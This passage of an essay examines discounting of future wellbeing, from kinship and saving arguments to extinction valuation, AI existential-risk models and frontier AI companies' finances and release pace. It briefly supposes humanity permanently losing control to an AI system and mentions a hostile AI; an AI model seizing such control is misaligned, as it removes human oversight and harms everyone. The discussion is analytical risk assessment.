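Stern himself thought one argument for a positive δ had some merit. It can be right for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers, and somewhat less about their grandchildren than about their children. Later generations are more distantly related to us, so perhaps it can also be right to care about each of them a little less than the one before.

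Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship" and defends it against the usual objections. He cares more about his wife than about other people, but he doesn't think she has a higher moral status. Someone can likewise give later people less weight without regarding them as lesser, which leaves a gap in Caney's argument. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn made a similar case against Stern in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*. They trace the idea to David Hume and think it probably matches how people around the world feel about later generations.

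Parfit accepted that family ties matter but denied that they could support a standard discount rate. One of his reasons was that the extra concern we owe to relatives comes on top of what we owe to everyone. Suppose a woman gives a stranger a weight of 1 and her child a weight of 10, and the extra 9 is halved with each generation. Her grandchild then has a weight of 5.5, her great-grandchild 3.25, and a descendant ten generations after her child about 1.01. The weight never falls below 1, because she has no reason to care less about a remote descendant than about a stranger alive today. Under a constant discount rate, it would keep falling towards zero.

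Mogensen agrees, and argues that this rules out Nordhaus's constant annual rate of 1.5%, which reduces the weight of wellbeing in 500 years by a factor of 1,710. To justify that through kinship, we would have to value one of our own as much as 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". The rate of pure time preference would have to decline over time instead, and then one generation's plans may not suit the next. Mogensen accepts this because the generations consist of different people with different families.

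Parfit's other reason was that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm, but Mogensen disagrees. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would divert it, but would think it wrong to do so if the one person were their own child. This is a good reply to Parfit, but it is of little help to a company, because a tie to someone can make harming them worse but doesn't make harming a stranger any better.

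Kinship also gives no reason to care less about a stranger in fifty years than about a stranger today. Mogensen agrees, and adds that many people in rich countries therefore have no basis for a positive δ when they compare helping poor countries now with protecting them from climate change later. He thinks kinship may still justify a positive δ when humanity acts as a whole, because the next generation will be the children of everyone now alive. But a company deciding about one waste pond doesn't act for humanity, and the people downstream are strangers to its managers whether they live now or in fifty years.

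### How much one generation must give up

Arrow found it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but thought that doing so would demand too much of the living. He used an argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, in which only the first generation can invest and each dollar it gives up pays every later generation a small sum. If δ is zero, the first generation's finite loss is always outweighed, because infinitely many generations gain. The first generation should then keep giving up more until it has almost nothing left.

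Arrow also considered a less artificial case, in which every generation can invest and output rises in proportion to capital. Ramsey had shown that with δ at zero the best share of income to save is then 1/η. Arrow cited estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two-thirds of all income. Ramsey had also noticed this problem, and gave the example of a family that ought to save about £300 of its £500 a year. Arrow called such a burden unacceptable and tentatively put δ at about 1%. With η at 1.5, that gives a social discount rate of just under 3% if incomes grow by 1.2% a year, and 4% if they grow by 2%.

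However, a δ of 1% barely reduces the burden. In the same model, the best share to save is

(1 − δ/r) / η

where r is the return on capital. With a return of 5% and η at 1.5, raising δ from zero to 1% lowers the share from 67% to 53%. Bringing it down to 25% would take a δ of about 3.1%. Much of the problem comes from the model, in which people get richer only by saving. As Ramsey pointed out, inventions that will make income easier to earn are a reason to save less now.

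Cowen and Parfit's more basic reply is that if we believe no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should apply that limit directly. Discounting is a poor substitute, they argue, because it also reduces the weight of catastrophes that would cost very little to prevent.

The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* quotes an example from Nordhaus that seems to show how unreasonable the demands of a low discount rate can be. Suppose scientists discover a flaw in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By Stern's method, it would be worth paying about $7 trillion, or 15% of the world's consumption at the time, to remove it. Nordhaus calls this completely absurd. The sum is so large because, with Stern's values, the damage grows with the economy almost as fast as discounting shrinks it. About half of the total comes from years after 2890.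 Part of the absurdity may therefore come from assuming that anyone could predict such a small loss that far ahead. A low δ doesn't require that assumption, since forecasters can reduce the expected damage to reflect their uncertainty.

The sacrifice argument concerns what a whole generation gives up, so it does not count against spending $1 million on a pond lining. Societies already accept stricter demands in some areas. Arrow notes that rules for nuclear waste require the chance of a leak to be very small over the next ten thousand years. He points out that such rules imply almost no discounting, since even a modest rate would give hardly any weight to deaths after a few hundred years.

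### What people now prefer

A more democratic defence is that people do discount the future. They borrow at interest, save less than Ramsey's model recommends, and vote for governments that do the same. Philosophers who insist on a δ of zero may seem to be overruling everyone else.

Preferring sooner to later deserves some respect within a single life. In the Marginal Revolution post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), Cowen describes a basketball fan who cares more about how the New York Knicks do in 2022 than in 2030. That preference may be irrational, but so is caring about the Knicks at all, and a theory based on satisfying people's preferences has to count it. The argument doesn't carry over to trades in which one generation gains and another loses, because no single person experiences both the gain and the loss and prefers the trade. In a law review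 article, Cowen therefore drops δ from the discounting formula for the long run and keeps the part that reflects growing wealth.

In their 1992 essay, Cowen and Parfit separate two questions that the democratic defence of discounting treats as one. The first is whether a government should override citizens who care little about the distant future, and perhaps it shouldn't. The second is whether those citizens are right to care so little, which a majority vote can't settle. The future people who would be harmed also have no vote.

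Even if people's current preferences decided the matter, they would not support corporate rates. The US government once required public projects to earn 10% a year after inflation, and later 7%, based on what companies earn. Arrow thinks such rates are indefensible even as a description of what people want, because corporate returns include a large reward for risk. Short-term US government debt returned only about 1% a year after inflation from 1889 to 1978. The prices of long leases also suggest that people accept much lower returns than companies demand.

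### Prices for money and weights for people

A finance chief might say that this debate is irrelevant because the company's 7% discount rate is its cost of capital, not a judgment about whether people in fifty years matter less.

Ramsey drew the same distinction. Someone who can lend money at an interest rate r should be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, because they can exchange one for the other. They have to discount money at r, whatever they think about later wellbeing. A person who weighs all generations equally would still use a 7% rate to compare two machines if the money could earn 7% elsewhere. The defence is correct for any project whose costs and benefits are all money the company pays or receives.

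The case for discounting is weaker when a sum of money stands in for a person. In the pond example, the company applies the 7% rate to a $10 million court judgment. The judgment is a real payment, but it is also the only figure in the company's calculation that reflects the death. When the company discounts the payment to $339,000 and leaves the pond unlined for that reason, it uses its cost of capital, a rate never meant for this purpose, to decide how much to do to keep someone alive.

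The Ramsey rule shows why the substitution goes wrong. The ηg part discounts an extra dollar because it will go to someone richer, but being rich doesn't make dying less bad. Richer people also pay more to avoid a risk of death, so the dollar value of a life should rise over time. If it rises by ηg a year, discounting it at δ + ηg leaves a net discount rate of only δ, which may be zero. With growth of 2% and η at 1, the $10 million value of a life would become about $27 million in fifty years. Discounted at 7%, that is about $914,000 today, almost enough to pay for the lining. A company that keeps the figure at $10 million is including growth in its discount rate but not in the value it gives to a life.

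### Investing now and compensating later

The best argument for applying a market rate even to people is opportunity cost, meaning what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. In the pond example, the company could skip the $1 million lining and instead invest $339,000 to compensate the victims in full. A later harm is cheaper to compensate because the money has longer to grow, so the argument doesn't require believing that later people matter less.

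Cowen and Parfit accept this reasoning but show that it depends on two conditions.

The first is that somebody actually sets the money aside. It makes no difference that compensation would have been cheap if the company won't pay it, perhaps because nobody will be able to tell which illnesses its waste caused. DuPont kept no fund for its neighbours in 1984. A company that saves $1 million on a lining will usually spend it on another project or pay it out to shareholders, and either way the shareholders keep any growth. Arrow makes a related point about governments. If a government could invest in private business at a constant return, its own projects should earn at least as much. But governments don't normally invest this way, and the taxes that pay for a public project mostly reduce consumption rather than investment, so the project has to be compared with what would really have happened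 to the money.

The fund also has to be large enough, which depends on what it can safely earn. A company's 7% is an average that includes bad decades and bankruptcies. A fund of $339,000 invested in risky assets might hold $10 million after fifty years or far less, and the victims would bear the shortfall. At the 1% that Arrow gives for short-term government debt, a fund would need about $6.1 million today to be sure of paying $10 million at today's prices. At 2% it would need $3.7 million. Lining the pond would cost the company less than either fund.

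The second condition, that money can make up for the loss, is often met. A farmer whose field the leak ruins can buy another, and a town can pipe in clean water from elsewhere. But the company can't compensate someone who is dead, even by paying the family $10 million. Money also can't fully make up for a serious birth defect or the extinction of a species.

A defender could drop the idea of compensation and count lives instead. At 7% growth, $1 million becomes $29.5 million in fifty years. At $10 million per life, that would save almost three people, while the lining saves only one. This argument treats people equally whenever they live, and it gives a charity choosing between two ways of helping strangers a serious reason to wait. But a charity that waits only fails to help someone sooner, whereas the company would be killing one person to save three others, and most people believe it is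 wrong to do this to someone who hasn't agreed. The company would also have to hold the money for fifty years and then spend all of it on saving lives, which no ordinary company plans to do.

### When a hurdle rate devalues people

A hurdle rate doesn't devalue anyone when a company uses it to choose between machines, shops or advertising campaigns. It also does no harm to future people if the company has already decided to protect them and uses the rate only to find the cheapest way of doing so. Suppose a company refuses to let its ponds leak at any date. It can use its 15% hurdle to choose between a lining that costs $1 million now and one that costs less but needs replacing every ten years. The calculation doesn't discount the harm from a leak fifty years from now, because the company has already ruled out leaks. Discounting also does no harm to future people when money can repair the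 damage, provided that a fund for the victims exists and can safely pay them.

The discount rate does devalue future people when their deaths or injuries enter the decision only as part of a discounted sum, and the company holds no money for them and could not make good the loss. The whole rate then works like pure time preference, because neither growing wealth nor the return on a fund justifies any of it. At a 15% hurdle rate and 2% inflation, a death in fifty years gets about one four-hundredth of the weight of a death now. A company could not defend that ratio by appealing to kinship, the limits of sacrifice or what the public wants.

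It is harder to say whether anyone has done wrong, because future people can get a low weight without anybody choosing it. Arrow considers a case in which each generation cares equally about all later ones, though less than about itself. Each generation can only pass capital to its children, who decide for themselves how much to hand on. Arrow shows that under some simplifying assumptions, the result is the same as if everyone discounted the future at a constant rate, although nobody does.

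A lack of malice doesn't by itself excuse the people involved. One view is that it does, because blame seems to need a bad motive or at least indifference, and a plant manager who follows the company's hurdle rate may have neither. But we blame a driver who turns without looking, even if the driver meant no harm, because looking was easy and the danger was obvious. Ramsey's phrase about a weak imagination describes a fault of this sort.

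Sidgwick held that the standard by which we judge an action need not be the aim people have in mind when they act. If everyone does better when managers follow a simple financial rule, managers may be right to follow it without thinking about humanity's happiness. But for the same reason, we can't infer from innocent motives that the rule is a good one. We have to look at its effects, including those on people who aren't born yet.

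Giving future people a low weight unintentionally is a moral failing when someone could have foreseen it and had the power to correct it. A junior analyst who has never heard of the pond meets neither condition. The executives who set the hurdle rate meet both if they know that divisions apply it to safety spending. Ignorance is a poor excuse for people who chose to remain ignorant, such as the DuPont executives who put off a study of PFOA exposure until someone sued.

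Sometimes no single person could have changed the result. Iris Marion Young argued that people who take part in an unjust process share a responsibility to work with others to reform it, even if none of them deserves blame. Her argument fits a manager whose company would lose business to less careful rivals if it acted alone, but not an executive who could exempt the pond lining from the hurdle rate by sending a memo.

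## How discounting treats the permanent loss of the future

When the pond leaks, one person dies and everyone else carries on. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and it would take away what people would have enjoyed in every later year. The loss from extinction is therefore a series of yearly benefits rather than a single sum like a clean-up bill.

### What the whole future is worth

Suppose humanity gets the same benefit u each year, starting next year, and we mark down later wellbeing at a yearly rate δ. Here δ covers any reason for giving later wellbeing less weight, not only pure time preference. The present value of the entire future is

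u/(1 + δ) + u/(1 + δ)^2 + u/(1 + δ)^3 + … = u/δ

The series never ends, but its terms shrink fast enough to give a finite total.

| Yearly rate | Value of the whole future, in years of present benefit | Share that comes after year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, a common hurdle rate | 6.7 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.9% |
| 1.5%, Nordhaus's pure time preference | 67 | 48% |
| 0.1%, Stern's rate | 1,000 | 95% |

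At a discount rate of 10%, a catastrophe that killed everyone fifty years from now would destroy less than 1% of the future's present value. Investors can value a company's shares with the same formula. With steady profits and a 10% cost of capital, a company is worth ten years of profit, and the catastrophe would reduce that by less than 1%. A board that cared only about the value of the shares would pay less than 1% of the company's value to prevent it.

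The formula also applies to an existential catastrophe that people survive. If humanity permanently lost control to an AI system and the yearly benefit halved for good, the loss would be half of u/δ.

### When the rate cancels out

A high discount rate doesn't always make people more reckless about extinction. Suppose a new technology would make life 5% better forever, but carries a one-off chance p of killing everyone immediately. The gamble is worth taking if

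(1 − p) × 1.05 × u/δ > u/δ

Since u/δ is on both sides, it cancels, and the highest acceptable risk is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, whether δ is 10% or 0.1%. A high rate reduces the value of both the future that extinction would destroy and the permanent gain by the same proportion.

The result is very different if the gain lasts only ten years. At a 10% discount rate, the next ten years account for 61% of the future's total discounted value. A 5% improvement during those years is worth about 3% of that total, so it justifies an extinction risk of about 3%. At a 0.1% rate, the next ten years account for only 1% of the total, and the same improvement justifies a risk of about 0.05%, roughly one-sixtieth as much.

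Many gains that look permanent are temporary in this sense. Suppose a company could release the technology now, or spend ten years removing the danger and then release it. Humanity gets the permanent 5% improvement either way, so releasing early adds only ten years of it. The acceptable risk is again about 3% at the higher rate and 0.05% at the lower one. The discount rate therefore doesn't affect whether a permanent improvement is worth a given risk, but it greatly affects how long it is worth waiting to make the improvement safer.

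In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) finds the same cancellation in a model of AI. In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. The discount rate cancels out because all the growth and risk arrive at once and survivors keep their higher consumption forever. How long society should use the AI then depends on η, the measure in the Ramsey rule of how quickly extra money loses its value. If η is 1, society should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If η is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction. Jones made up the 1% figure for illustration, and the results are very sensitive to it. At 2% a year, society shouldn't use the AI at all, even if η is 1.

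The discount rate matters again in a fuller version of the model, where the economy keeps growing at 2% a year without AI. People would then eventually become rich anyway, so part of AI's benefit is only that they become rich sooner. With η at 2, wellbeing also has a ceiling, so even unlimited consumption does a limited amount of good. Jones finds that an AI that immediately delivered unlimited consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of 7.1%. Giving the future more weight lowers the justified risk to 3.1%, and it falls to zero as discounting disappears. Putting a 15% discount rate into the same formula raises the justified risk to 12.6%.

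Giving the future more weight can also strengthen the case for the gamble. If the AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk in Jones's model would be 30% at the original discount rate and 91% at the lower one. Every later generation would benefit from longer lives, so this benefit counts for more when later generations are given more weight. But this assumes that society must take the gamble now or never. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. If the same medical advances would still come after a delay, the gain from hurrying is again temporary.

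### Discounting because nobody may be there

Even someone who rejects pure time preference has a reason to discount later wellbeing, since there may be no people left to enjoy it. The hazard rate is the probability of extinction in a given year if it hasn't already happened. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance that humanity survives to year t is (1 − h)^t. Multiplying future benefits by this chance shrinks them almost exactly as a discount rate of h would.

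This is where Stern's 0.1% comes from. It implies that humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving each century. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*. If Ng is right, the future is worth 10,000 years of present benefit rather than 1,000. Someone who found the two estimates equally credible should average these values, not the rates. The average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.018%, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. The low-risk case dominates the average because people are much more likely to exist in the distant future if the risk of extinction stays low.

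Even much higher estimates of existential risk don't justify the discount rates companies use. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, which is about 0.18% a year if spread evenly over a century. A 15% discount rate would be justified on this basis only if humanity had about one chance in 1,100 of surviving another fifty years.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who accept that extinction is more likely will become more impatient and invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. In their model, everyone faces a yearly chance of dying individually and a yearly chance that all of humanity dies. A selfish person treats these alike, because either would end that person's enjoyment. Someone who cares equally about descendants mostly stops worrying about individual deaths, because new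 people replace those who die, but having children provides no insurance against extinction. If the population is constant, the chance of extinction is that person's only reason to discount the future.

How much a higher risk of extinction weakens the case for an investment depends on whether the investment affects that risk. Planting a forest that pays off in fifty years, for example, does not. If the chance of extinction is 1% each year, there is about a 61% chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy the forest. At 5%, that chance falls to about 8%, which greatly weakens the case for planting it.

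A project that permanently halved the hazard rate would double the value of the future, whether the rate started at 1% or 5%. At 1%, the future is worth about 100 years of benefit, and the project adds another 100. At 5%, the future is worth about 20 years, and the project adds 20. The project does less good in the more dangerous world, as Growiec and Prettner predict, but even there it would be worth doing if it meant giving up less than 20 years of everything humanity enjoys.

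Growiec and Prettner accept one exception to their paradox, for measures that people believe will reduce the risk of extinction. That exception covers most preventive measures. The paradox is most convincing for early research, when nobody can yet show that it will make extinction less likely, and for measures that take decades to have any effect.

### Whether a company may count on a hazard it creates

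Suppose an AI company believes that its technology creates a 2% chance of extinction each year. Its finance staff are assessing a safety programme whose benefits will arrive over the next fifty years. They multiply the benefits in year fifty by 36%, the chance that anyone will still be alive. But if the programme removes the danger, that chance is close to 100%, so by using 36% the staff are valuing the programme as if it will fail.

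The mistake also gets worse as the product becomes more dangerous, because a higher hazard rate gives less weight to the people the company is endangering. *Non-Linear Discounting and Default Compensation* (2020) points out a similar oddity in banks' accounting. When a bank becomes less likely to repay its debts, those debts are worth less, so the bank appears to be worth more. Banks usually keep this effect separate from the balance sheet. The paper also argues that smaller disasters should lower the discount rate, since survivors have to cover the obligations of those who didn't survive.

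A company can avoid the circularity by giving each option its own hazard rate. Without the safety programme, the hazard is 2% a year and the future is worth about 50 years of benefit. If the programme would cut the hazard to 1%, it would raise that value to about 100 years, so the programme itself is worth about 50 years of benefit. The company doesn't have to decide in advance how likely extinction is.

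The company can still use the hazard rate for decisions that don't affect that rate. Someone choosing between two pension plans should allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to collect, whatever the source of the danger. A company may also treat danger from its rivals as given if nothing it does will change their behaviour, but it can't treat the danger it adds itself that way. If each of five companies treats the other four's contribution as fixed and includes its own in the hazard rate, all five will discount the future at a rate they could jointly lower.

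### How much worse extinction is than near-extinction

The philosopher David Thorstad begins *High risk, low reward* with Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison between a war that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. By number of deaths, the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it was many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild over the following centuries, while the second would prevent all the lives that might have come later.

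A high discount rate nearly erases this difference. Suppose the first war removes 99% of the yearly benefit for 300 years, after which humanity fully recovers, while the second causes extinction. At a 10% rate, the discounted loss equals 9.9 years of benefit for the first war and 10 for the second, so extinction is only 1% worse. At 0.1%, the losses are about 257 and 1,000 years, which makes extinction almost four times as bad. As the rate approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit.

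Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that the size of the lost future makes preventing existential catastrophe extraordinarily valuable. Ord estimates the natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000 per century. If people eliminated the dangers they create themselves, humanity could then expect to last about a million years. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living for eighty years, that future would contain about 100 trillion more lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 100 million lives.

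Thorstad objects that people who make this argument often believe the danger is high, which would make the expected future much shorter. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. The expected future is then worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

In this model, halving the risk in the present century alone is worth half a century, however large the risk is. If the risk is 20% in every century, halving it in this one adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, counting the present one. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but to the chance of a future worth fifty centuries. Even removing this century's risk completely is never worth more than one extra century. The 100 million lives in the earlier calculation depended on humanity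 being safe afterwards.

Ord and others think humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils", after which it will learn to control its technology. Thorstad agrees that this could make the argument work, but only if the period is short and the risk then falls very low. The table uses Thorstad's model to value a measure that cuts extinction risk from 20% to 18% in this century only.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Dangerous period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
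|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Worth 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile AI or an engineered disease, which could travel there too. Greater wisdom might help, but nobody has explained how it would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that richer societies spend more on safety because they value extra consumption less. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who fear extinction fear new technology. The model also assumes that society spends its money wisely, which it may not. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period, which some people at AI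 companies would consider the most important one.

A critic can accept every number in the table and still reject the conclusion. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a modest chance of near-perfect safety keeps the expected loss enormous. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, that possibility alone makes the measure worth 16 centuries. Thorstad can only get a small figure if he is almost certain that humanity will never become safe, and his doubts about particular routes to safety don't establish that.

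For a company deciding how much to spend on safety, this dispute matters less than it seems. Even on the lowest figure in the table, a tenth of a century, cutting the risk by two percentage points is worth ten years of everything humanity enjoys. Thorstad's argument counts against treating the loss of the future as a reason to neglect poverty or disease, but it gives very little support to a company that would rather not pay for safety tests.

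### Whether people who never exist lose anything

Some people reject the whole calculation because they think someone who never exists can't be harmed by missing out on a good life. On this view, we should make people's lives go well, but we have no reason to create more people so that there are more good lives. Extinction would then be terrible for the eight billion people who die in it, but the absence of later generations would be no further loss.

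This view still protects many future people. In the pond example, the thirty-year-old man whose parents haven't met will exist and will be poisoned, so he has a complaint. The view gives a different result when the decision also determines whether people will exist at all. On this view, a company that ended humanity next year would harm no future people, because they would never exist. Many people will find it hard to believe that the company would be responsible only for the deaths of the living.

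The view also has trouble with choices that change who is born. Suppose a policy makes life much worse in two centuries, but also changes which couples meet, so that nobody alive then would have existed otherwise. The policy seems clearly wrong, but if their lives are still worth living, it hasn't made any of them worse off. A defender could say that we should make life good for whoever is born, without wanting more people to be born. That answer keeps most of our duties to future people but doesn't give extinction the special importance that Parfit gave it.

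Someone who gives future generations no weight can still support very large spending to prevent extinction. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) makes that assumption. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, more than the country's yearly output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%, Americans accepted a loss of about 4% of output.

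In Jones's main case, AI creates a 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending one year's entire output would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output each year for ten years. Adding one future generation as large as the present population raises the figure to 29.5%.

Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. The argument for spending therefore depends much more on finding safety measures that work than on how much future generations matter.

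Jones's estimate of the best level of safety spending also depends on the discount rate, even though it counts only people who are already alive. Jones discounts at about 1% a year. Using a 15% hurdle rate instead, with the value of a life unchanged, lowers the best spending in the main case from 15.8% of output to about 1.6%. The higher rate cuts the weight of a harm ten years away by less than three-quarters, but spending falls by more because even the first dollars spent on safety then barely pay for themselves.

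### Why market prices may not show the danger

Investors have money at stake, so their forecasts might be a better guide to the risk of extinction than the opinions of philosophers or AI companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should reflect what investors expect. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, or dead by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

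Under the Ramsey rule, with η at 1 and pure time preference at 1%, economic growth of 1% a year implies an interest rate of 2% after inflation. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters, Chow and colleagues found that higher long-term rates have gone with faster growth. In the blog post where they first made the argument, they observed that interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either AI on this scale was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong.

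An expected boom would be much easier to see in interest rates than expected extinction. Suppose every investor believed there was a 20% chance of extinction within thirty years. A thirty-year bond would have to pay only about 0.75 percentage points more each year to compensate for the chance that nobody would be alive to collect. Changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide an increase that small. A rise in rates also wouldn't show whether investors expected extraordinary wealth or extinction, since both expectations raise rates.

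Traders have little reason to correct a price that ignores the risk of extinction. A trader who bets that a company will go bankrupt gets paid when it does, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or collect. A trader who bets on extinction can profit only if other investors come to share the fear before it happens. The trader could also borrow heavily and spend the money now, but few lenders would agree to this on a large scale.

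Comparing the prices of different investments doesn't reveal how likely investors think extinction is either. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect if money still has value then. Suppose one asset will pay $100 in thirty years and another will pay $200. If the chance of extinction before then rises from zero to 20%, both lose a fifth of their value, and the second still costs twice as much as the first.

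Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025, and found that long-term interest rates fell, contrary to expectation. Rates fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

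Taken literally, the standard theory implies that the releases made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or an end to scarcity. Neither is an obvious reaction to faster progress in AI, and the falls could have other causes. If AI mainly enriches people who are already wealthy, they may save more of the gains and push interest rates down. AI could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence that investors consider extinction unlikely, or have thought about it at all.

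Share prices are no better as a warning. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote from Chen's outline, models investors who buy AI stocks as insurance against AI taking their jobs. This demand makes the stocks more expensive, but a higher chance of extinction reduces the premium because the insurance would pay nothing after extinction. That reduction reflects only the dividends that shareholders would lose. A 1% chance of extinction next year takes about 1% off the value of a bakery's shares and about 1% off an AI company's, although only the AI company might be causing the danger.

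If markets registered the danger correctly, companies would become less patient. If interest rates rose by 0.75 percentage points, the cost of capital for the company with the waste pond could rise from 7% to 7.75%. The present value of its $10 million payment in fifty years would then fall from $339,000 to about $239,000. The lower figure is reasonable for the pond, since the company won't have to pay if nobody is left. But an AI company that used the higher rate to judge its own safety work would spend less on preventing extinction because investors had recognized that extinction was likely.

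## Time horizons at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies have unusually long financial horizons. Their investors accept losses now in the hope of enormous profits later, and the companies sign decades-long contracts for computing power. But they also release new models every few months, and their executives worry about what rivals will do if they pause.

### Investors who wait for distant profits

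Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). In its latest reported quarter, the company had made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

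Investors who pay that price are paying mostly for profits the company does not yet earn. At a 10% cost of capital, a company is worth $1.5 trillion if it earns a steady $150 billion a year from next year on. If the profits start five years later, they have to be $242 billion a year to justify the same value. An investor who cared only about the next few quarters would not buy the shares at this price unless they expected to sell them to someone more patient.

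Anthropic has also made large, long-term spending commitments. On 2 November 2026 it disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and the infrastructure behind it (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. The table follows the schedule in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

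| Period | Payments due |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion |

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is conditional or comes with a right to cancel, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But the total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

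Other AI companies are spending on a similar scale. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion on capital investments in 2025, and Meta spent about $72 billion. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June 2026. These figures measure different things. Alphabet and Meta also depend less on patient investors, because they can fund their spending from the profits of their older businesses.

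Long commitments can also force a company to hurry. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the first year. The payments then average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for unused capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will produce. He said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. With $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, Anthropic could easily survive a three-month delay to one model, but probably not several years without growth.

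Some of Anthropic's financing adds to the pressure. The company owes 9% interest on $42 billion of notes that cover its rent for Broadcom's chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest compounds, and a debt growing at 9% a year doubles in about eight years. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

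### Short gaps between releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in June 2026 and an updated version in September. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April and announced another model, Astra, in September.

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that within a fortnight in June, both companies published warnings that AI was advancing too fast and filed confidentially to list their shares. Anthropic's warning called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries. A company that wanted everyone to slow down, but wouldn't do it alone, would also issue warnings and keep releasing models, so the releases don't show that the warnings are insincere, as a cynic might claim.

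In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess the safety of its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation and other improvements had made its tests faster.

Anthropic's September update loosened some safeguards shortly before the company went public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Anthropic said medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Customers had complained that earlier versions refused legitimate requests, so part of the change may have corrected mistakes without making the models more dangerous. In the same week, OpenAI said it would initially limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, although it was also preparing to go public.

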